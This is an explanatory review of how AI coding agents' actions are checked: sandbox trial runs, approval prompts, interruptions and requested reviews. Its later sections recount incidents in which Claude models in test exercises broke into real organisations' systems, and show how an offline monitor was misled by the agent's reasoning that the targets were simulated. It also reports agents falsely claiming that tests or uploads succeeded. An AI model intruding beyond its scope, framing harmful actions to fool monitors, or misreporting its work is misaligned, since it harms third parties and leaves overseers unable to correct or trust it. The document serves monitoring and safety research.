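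### Running the command before approving it

Both reviewers usually have to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common command that normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it removes depends on a file in the project called a Makefile, so the same command might delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell which will happen.

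The Caper system runs the command before reviewing it, in a sandbox that it can restore to its earlier state. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the sandbox and gives the agent a reason.

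Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks. On 682 development tasks that could easily lead to harm, harm occurred in 6.7% of runs with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. The second benchmark had 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a project tool that destroyed a file. Caper failed to prevent the harm in 7.8% of these tasks, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the others. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper wrongly blocked 1% of these.

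The twin commands show why a reviewer's evidence matters. Reviewers that relied on a command's text tended to block both the dangerous command and its harmless twin. When Wu and colleagues gave a reviewer a prediction of the command's effects, it prevented more harm but raised as many false alarms as before. When the reviewer saw the observed effects, it prevented more harm and raised fewer false alarms. Park and Choi's judge had to predict signups and had a similar problem.

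One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode, but it ran with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and another company's model as the working agent, so its results don't measure the gate that Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues also built the second benchmark themselves, around the kind of harm Caper is designed to detect.

A trial run works only if the software can undo it. Wu and colleagues disable the network in the sandbox, because restoring files on one machine can't undo a change on another. If an agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, Caper would record the attempted connection but couldn't observe the deletion. The reviewer would then have to decide, as auto mode's classifier does, whether "clean up old branches" gave permission to delete them.

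## Human approval and review that a person requests

A permission prompt lets users quickly clarify what a classifier would otherwise have to infer. For example, someone who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether that included the branches on the server. Prompts work only if people read them, and Anthropic's August 2026 study with paid testers suggests that many don't.

### One dangerous command per session

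Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or refused commands as prompts came up. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a prompt showed a dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

The testers refused 13.6% of these commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

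| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both reviewers would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers missed too many commands to be useful as a second check. Shared blind spots don't explain the small improvement, since the correlation between the testers' misses and auto mode's is only about 0.09.

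The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who already clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain much of why about five in six testers approved the command early in a session.

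The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code wasn't theirs and they had no live system at risk. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode.

A more serious limitation is that the study's design removed the main advantage of asking users, which is that they know what they agreed to. Judging this was auto mode's main weakness in March. The testers had no project of their own for the agent to misunderstand, so the study measured whether people notice an alarming command but not whether they can recognise one they never asked for.

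Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode in this study, and its article doesn't list the commands. The article also announced that auto mode would become the default, so the company had a reason to want this result. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented the next day that auto mode was surely better than constantly asking people to approve things, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

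### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 also covered sessions in which people approved commands themselves. The sessions came from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model scored each one from 0 to 10 for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant leaking a company's entire source code. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

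These users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the tester study. But the share of flagged sessions that involve serious harm depends on what the safety systems flag as well as on how much harm occurs. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 10 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag those 10 in each mode, plus 149 harmless sessions in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, although the two modes are equally safe. Something like this could happen if the safety systems flag sessions for attempted commands, even those that auto mode blocks.

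Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have differed in experience or in how close they worked to live systems. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or how many of the harmful commands in manual sessions had appeared in an approval prompt. Some may have run under a rule the user had set earlier. The comparison fits the tester study, but it is weak evidence by itself.

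### Why people approve commands and reject plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. In March, Anthropic put the figure at 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, a habit called approval fatigue that develops when prompts are frequent and almost always harmless. But the rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them, so users who refuse 3% could even be too cautious.

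Rejecting a plan also differs in meaning from refusing a command. A user may reject a plan because they want a smaller change or another method, which is easy to request before the work starts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired or short of time.

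Plans are probably also easier to judge. Most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in use. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the information in a prompt matters. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hostile text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

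Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
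| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People with the plain prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though making twelve decisions is unlikely to tire anyone. Lack of information can therefore lead people to give approvals that look careless even when they aren't tired. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance. Real users have less reason to be suspicious than these volunteers did, because far fewer than half of the prompts they see are dangerous.

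Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so a tool that explained every command properly might make fatigue worse. One remedy is to have a model choose which actions people see.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways for people to review an agent's actions. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group saw only 10 actions that a model had picked out, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group wrote rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and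 blocked about 40%.

So people with fewer prompts were no more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter. If the model had made the decisions itself, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the 11 that the task required. The people who made the final decision let nearly all the required actions through. Some of their approvals of unrequested actions may also have been sensible, since 84% of them allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 30% allowed a public post that the user was travelling.

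The gap between 97% and 39% therefore has several likely causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Fatigue is probably one, since Anthropic's testers did much worse late in a session. Other likely causes are that most commands deserve approval, prompts often don't show what a command will do, and a plan gives people more to disagree with.

### Ways around the prompts

Many users respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

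Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. It considers the two nearly equivalent, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks turned off.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". Others switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits. One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, which lets the agent act without asking for approval.

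*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without approval. The reports can't show how risky letting agents act without approval is, because they leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

The 97% approval rate counts only the prompts that people still see, not the commands that their rules let through. These rules also affect how auto mode compares with manual approval, because a user who allows all Python commands has no reviewer for those commands under manual approval.

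### When people interrupt an agent

People who stop approving individual commands may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.)

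Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The default settings also contribute, since new users had to approve each action unless they changed the defaults.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted for reasons that had little to do with errors, such as having enough help to continue alone (7%) or changing their requirements (5%).

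*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people also took over before anything had gone wrong, especially to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo. They did this mostly on tasks they had already repeated because of earlier errors. A reviewer that reads only the current run would have no record of those errors.

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in sessions that open-source developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. In about 46% of turns, users let the agent finish and then objected to the result. Each finding could be right for its own group, since developers who publish their sessions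 may work differently from Anthropic's other customers.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 coding sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat. It reports 16,118 cases in which the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Only 9% of these had a resolution visible in the logs. Of the resolved cases, the agent fixed 91% after the developer objected and 3% on its own.

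These percentages are weak evidence of how well agents catch their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues counted a case only if the developer had objected or corrected the agent. Their count would usually leave out errors that the agent quietly fixed and errors that nobody noticed.

In 27% of the cases developers objected to, the agent had misread the request, which the person who made it is well placed to notice. In 23%, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. Developers caught these false reports, but a convincing one could lead someone to think there was nothing to check.

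### Reviews on request

A person with doubts can also ask a model to check the work. Trębacz and colleagues describe two ways to request a review from OpenAI's code reviewer, which also reviews code automatically. A developer can type /review in Codex before sending changes to the shared repository, and anyone working on a pull request can comment "@codex review". Many OpenAI engineers use /review, which lets them fix mistakes before their colleagues see the code.

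Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for research work, has a reviewer that runs automatically after the agent's responses and periodically during long tasks, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user can also start it at any time with "Request review". Automatic review is on by default for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. On the cheaper Pro plan, it is off until the user turns it on for a session. Reviews count towards the plan's usage limits.

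The reviewer reads the agent's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what code ran. It then checks whether the agent's claims match this evidence. It can catch a result the agent reported without computing, a number that contradicts the file it came from, or a citation that doesn't support the claim. Each finding includes the claim and the evidence, and the agent must correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply.

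The reviewer doesn't rerun analyses or judge whether the method suited the research question. Suppose a biologist asks whether a drug slows the growth of certain cells, and the agent reports a 12% reduction. The reviewer could discover that the results file shows 2%, or that the analysis never ran. But if the agent had compared treated cells from one laboratory with untreated cells from another, the file might well show 12%, and the claim would match the record. The reviewer might still object to the word "slows", because it can flag a conclusion that the method doesn't support, but its role doesn't include telling the biologist that the study needed a different comparison.

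This gap is serious for research because poor research design was the main reason the agents' papers failed in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Users can add their own criteria to the reviewer or create other specialist reviewers, so a biologist who knows that laboratories differ could have the software check for those differences. The documentation gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

### When a request helps

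Someone who requests a review often knows things that aren't in the transcript, such as which customer depends on a feature or how the agent failed last week. They can also focus the review on the work that worries them. Anthropic's advice that people review high-stakes changes themselves doesn't contradict the tester study, because deliberately checking one database change is a different task from answering a fiftieth approval prompt.

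The cost is that work nobody doubts gets no review. Suppose that 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and that developers request a review for 20 of the 100, including 5 of the faulty ones. The reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Requested reviews | Automatic reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 20 | 100 |
| Faulty changes caught | 4 | 8 |
| Faulty changes missed or never reviewed | 6 | 2 |
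| False alarms | 1.5 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 73% | 47% |

The developers' doubts are useful, since a quarter of the changes they send for review are faulty, compared with a tenth of all changes. Requested reviews therefore find more faults per review and raise fewer false alarms per fault caught. But six faulty changes still get through, and a better reviewer would help with only one of them, because nobody asked for a review of the other five.

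A user's decision to request a review can also depend on how the agent describes its own work. The user in the branch example might have been alarmed by "I removed 14 old branches", but "cleanup complete" would have given them less reason to look. Even if the reviewer would read independent evidence, the user may request the review too late, or never, because the agent's message sounded fine.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing reviews that a person requests with automatic ones. In this study of AI review tools on GitHub, developers acted on 14.4% of the valid comments from manually triggered reviews and 9.0% of those from automatic reviews. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 104 of the comments came from manually triggered reviews. For the most popular tool, the rates were 12.8% and 6.8%,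 and the difference was significant.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues suggest that large numbers of automatic comments make developers less willing to respond. Developers who ask for a review may also be more willing to act on it, or may ask for one when the code is worse. The researchers counted a review as manually triggered if the project had set a condition for running it, such as someone attaching a label to the pull request. The tools used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old.

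More importantly, the study measured how often developers acted on comments, not how many faults each kind of review caught. No published study seems to have compared how many faults requested and automatic review catch. Researchers could ask developers to mark the changes they would send for review, then review every change and count the faults in the unmarked ones.

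## Reviewing the record after the Claude security incidents

People usually request a review when they have some reason for doubt, and for months nobody had reason to doubt a handful of Anthropic's security tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. By September 9 it had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and had used several kinds of reviewer to examine the records of three of them.

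### Four exercises that reached real systems

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden information. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), and no person took part.

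| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took user data from a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Real, but included in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Simulated |
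| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |

The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.

Here the user's message was false, whereas in the branch example the agent misread a vague but honest request. Hiding the agent's prose from a reviewer would therefore remove only part of the false framing, because the rest is in the user's message.

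### The same runs under different monitors

Anthropic tested its reviewers on every incident except the one involving Opus 4.6, which it had found too recently. The percentages are shares of the agent's actions that each reviewer flagged or blocked:

| Reviewer | What it read | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | Transcript, including the agent's reasoning | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident |
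| The same monitor without the reasoning | User's messages, tool calls and results | About 50% | Not reported | Probably no flag |
| Auto mode | User's messages and tool calls | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The offline monitor is an out-of-loop reviewer that reads records afterward. A copy of Claude Opus 4.8 flags suspicious actions, and a second stage filters the flags. In the Mythos 5 run, the agent repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the agent's actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

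This is the cleanest comparison in the table because the monitor and the run stayed the same. Removing the reasoning also shortened the transcript, which may have helped the monitor a little. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from a separate Mythos 5 incident. It warned that faulty reasoning can make harmful actions look harmless to monitors that read the reasoning, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*.

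In the internal model's run, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. Anthropic suggests that the rest of the transcript may not have shown clearly that anyone had been harmed. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and act if either version flags the run. That would have caught all three incidents, but it would also add false alarms, and Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either version.

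Anthropic concludes that auto mode, Claude Code's permission gate, would have stopped two of the three incidents. The difference between auto mode's results and the offline monitor's can't be attributed to their inputs alone, because their instructions and purposes also differ. Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little of the internal model's run because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block. Auto mode also can't see tool results, where signs of a real company would appear, but the offline monitor could see them and would probably still have missed the incident without the model's reasoning.

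Blocking even 7% of the internal model's actions might have brought in a person. At that rate, an agent would reach auto mode's limit of 20 refusals after about 290 actions, and the model took more than 1,300 actions in total. Anthropic discusses only the other limit, three refusals in a row. Either limit helps only if someone is available to respond.

In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

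Two other kinds of reviewer caught all three incidents, for very different reasons. One was the set of classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. They flagged each incident within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an attack. They would have stopped a properly sealed exercise just as quickly. Anthropic leaves both these classifiers and auto mode out of its security tests because they flag so much.

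The other kind is a live monitor that Anthropic built after the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it detects when a model aggressively probes or escapes its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This task is narrower than deciding whether an attack is part of an exercise, and it doesn't depend on what the agent believes. Anthropic reports that these monitors catch the behaviour reliably but gives no rates. Detecting the incidents that prompted their design is also weaker evidence than detecting new ones.

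These figures are not miss rates in the usual sense, because many of the actions in each run were harmless and a perfect reviewer would not flag all of them. Even 1% of the Mythos 5 run's nearly 1,900 actions is about 19 flags. Whether the offline monitor misses such an incident depends on how many flags pass its second stage and reach a person.

### Tool outputs without the preceding context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had dismissed, Anthropic also showed each tool output from the run to a separate instance of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. Anthropic did much the same with the evidence the internal model had weighed when trying to work out whether the internet was real.

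| Model | Judged real during the run | Judged real without the context |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

This is close to a direct test of framing, because the same model saw the same evidence without the surrounding account. Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but mostly didn't after reading the prompt and its own earlier conclusions.

The two columns also differ in that the separate instances had to answer a question about each output, while the 1% counts remarks that Mythos 5 made unprompted. It made no remark either way for 27% of its actions. Excluding those raises the share in which it called the evidence real only to about 1.5%.

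A more serious limitation is that Anthropic doesn't report how the separate instances judged outputs from exercises that really were simulated. Designers make such exercises look realistic, so a reviewer without the context might call many of them real too. The context also included a legitimate reason for doubt, the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. The test therefore shows that context greatly changed the verdict, but not how accurate a reviewer without context would be.

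Some models recognized that the account was wrong even after reading all of it. Anthropic paused the runs just before harmful steps and asked nine models, each in the agent's place, whether the systems were real. The newer Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% of its answers in the Mythos 5 runs and about 79% in the internal model runs. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so in 22% or fewer. The offline monitor also uses Opus 4.8, so a different model might have made a better monitor while reading the same material. However, answering as the agent is a different task from monitoring one, and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of different models as monitors.

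### Whether correcting the belief changed the behaviour

If a false belief had caused the Mythos 5 incident, better evidence should have stopped it. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

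A blunt statement worked better. When one line in a tool's output identified the host as a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. But in AISI's own incident, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test.

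Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but treated access as permitted. Extra evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often it touched the company's system in replays, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69% of replays to 23%. A reviewer that checked only whether the target was real would have added no new information.

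Corrections also worked better when they were recent. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This is a problem for any in-loop reviewer that comments early and then lets the agent carry on, whereas a gate that checks every action doesn't rely on the agent to keep following an earlier comment.

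Questioning the agent was an unreliable way to review its actions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When it admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

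More specific questions helped with Opus 4.7. The model answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's staff knew from the start that the systems were real, so they could not make the offline monitor's mistake. But at first they largely accepted the models' explanation for attacking the systems. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs the model). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated.

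Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this explanation, reporting that Mythos 5 had published its package "believing it was part of a simulation". According to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic also gave Congress a similar explanation and later withdrew it.

The July article already contained some of the evidence against this reading. It quoted Mythos 5's early remark that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and it criticised how far the model went. By August 31, Anthropic was describing two alignment problems as well as a security failure. On September 9, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

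The change was just as large for the internal model. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that its most recent model stopped once it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic made the July mistake partly because it moved quickly. It identified the three incidents within a day of starting its search and published its account six days later. A configuration error is also a more comfortable explanation for a company than a flaw in its models. The prompt was false, so the first explanation had some basis but was incomplete.

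The September reading is also uncertain. Anthropic relied heavily on models to classify the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Tools for interpreting a model's internal activity found a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, but these tools can produce false results, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone can't establish a bad motive, and notes that closer study of worrying behaviour has mostly turned up innocent explanations. In this case, closer study weakened an initial innocent explanation.

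### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to look for these runs and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, and found the fourth incident in the missing set. That incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier. The earliest of the other three happened in April.

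Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. The first stage filtered for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first stage is sensibly designed, because a network address appears in the record regardless of what the agent believed about it. The second is harder to assess, since a Claude model had already accepted Mythos 5's account once. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

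Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Separately, while cleaning up its training tasks, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

### Late review and faster alarms

In the months after the incidents, Anthropic could gather evidence that no reviewer has in the middle of a run. It could compare several incidents, question the models at any point and replay a decision with one fact changed. Without those replays, it might still believe that its newest model reliably stops when it recognises a real target. It also notified the affected organisations, and the two it had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins.

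Reviewing the record afterward could not undo the intrusions. The malicious package was online for less than an hour before the security systems of PyPI, the public registry that hosted it, removed it automatically. By then, 15 systems had installed it. PyPI's systems didn't need access to Claude's reasoning, which they lacked, because they could inspect the package itself. But they could only remove the package, not alert Anthropic that one of its tests had gone wrong.

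AISI's incident shows that an outside signal can bring people in much sooner. AISI was testing Mythos 5 and had deliberately given it internet access. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and stopped all related tests. A Tor alarm might have missed Anthropic's incidents, but an alarm for any outside connection from a supposedly sealed test might have caught them.

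Even that review started after the agent had acted. Anthropic's new live monitors, whose design is based on what the slower reviews found, are meant to act sooner. Anthropic also now advises outside testers to verify before each test that the environment is sealed, and to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake, whereas the original statement became false and gave the models a reason to doubt what they saw.

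### METR's investigation

Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation of all four incidents by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gets wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and can interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had been calling for investigations like this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine the most serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' work in depth, and to ask what motivated the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

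METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. On November 5, METR published a report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

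METR's other recent work shows how much a review's independence can vary. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's own report, much like a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November report, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk.

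If similar terms apply to the incidents, readers may learn METR's verdict without being able to check much of the evidence. But Anthropic has released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, so anyone can compare what the model wrote in that run with what its tools returned.
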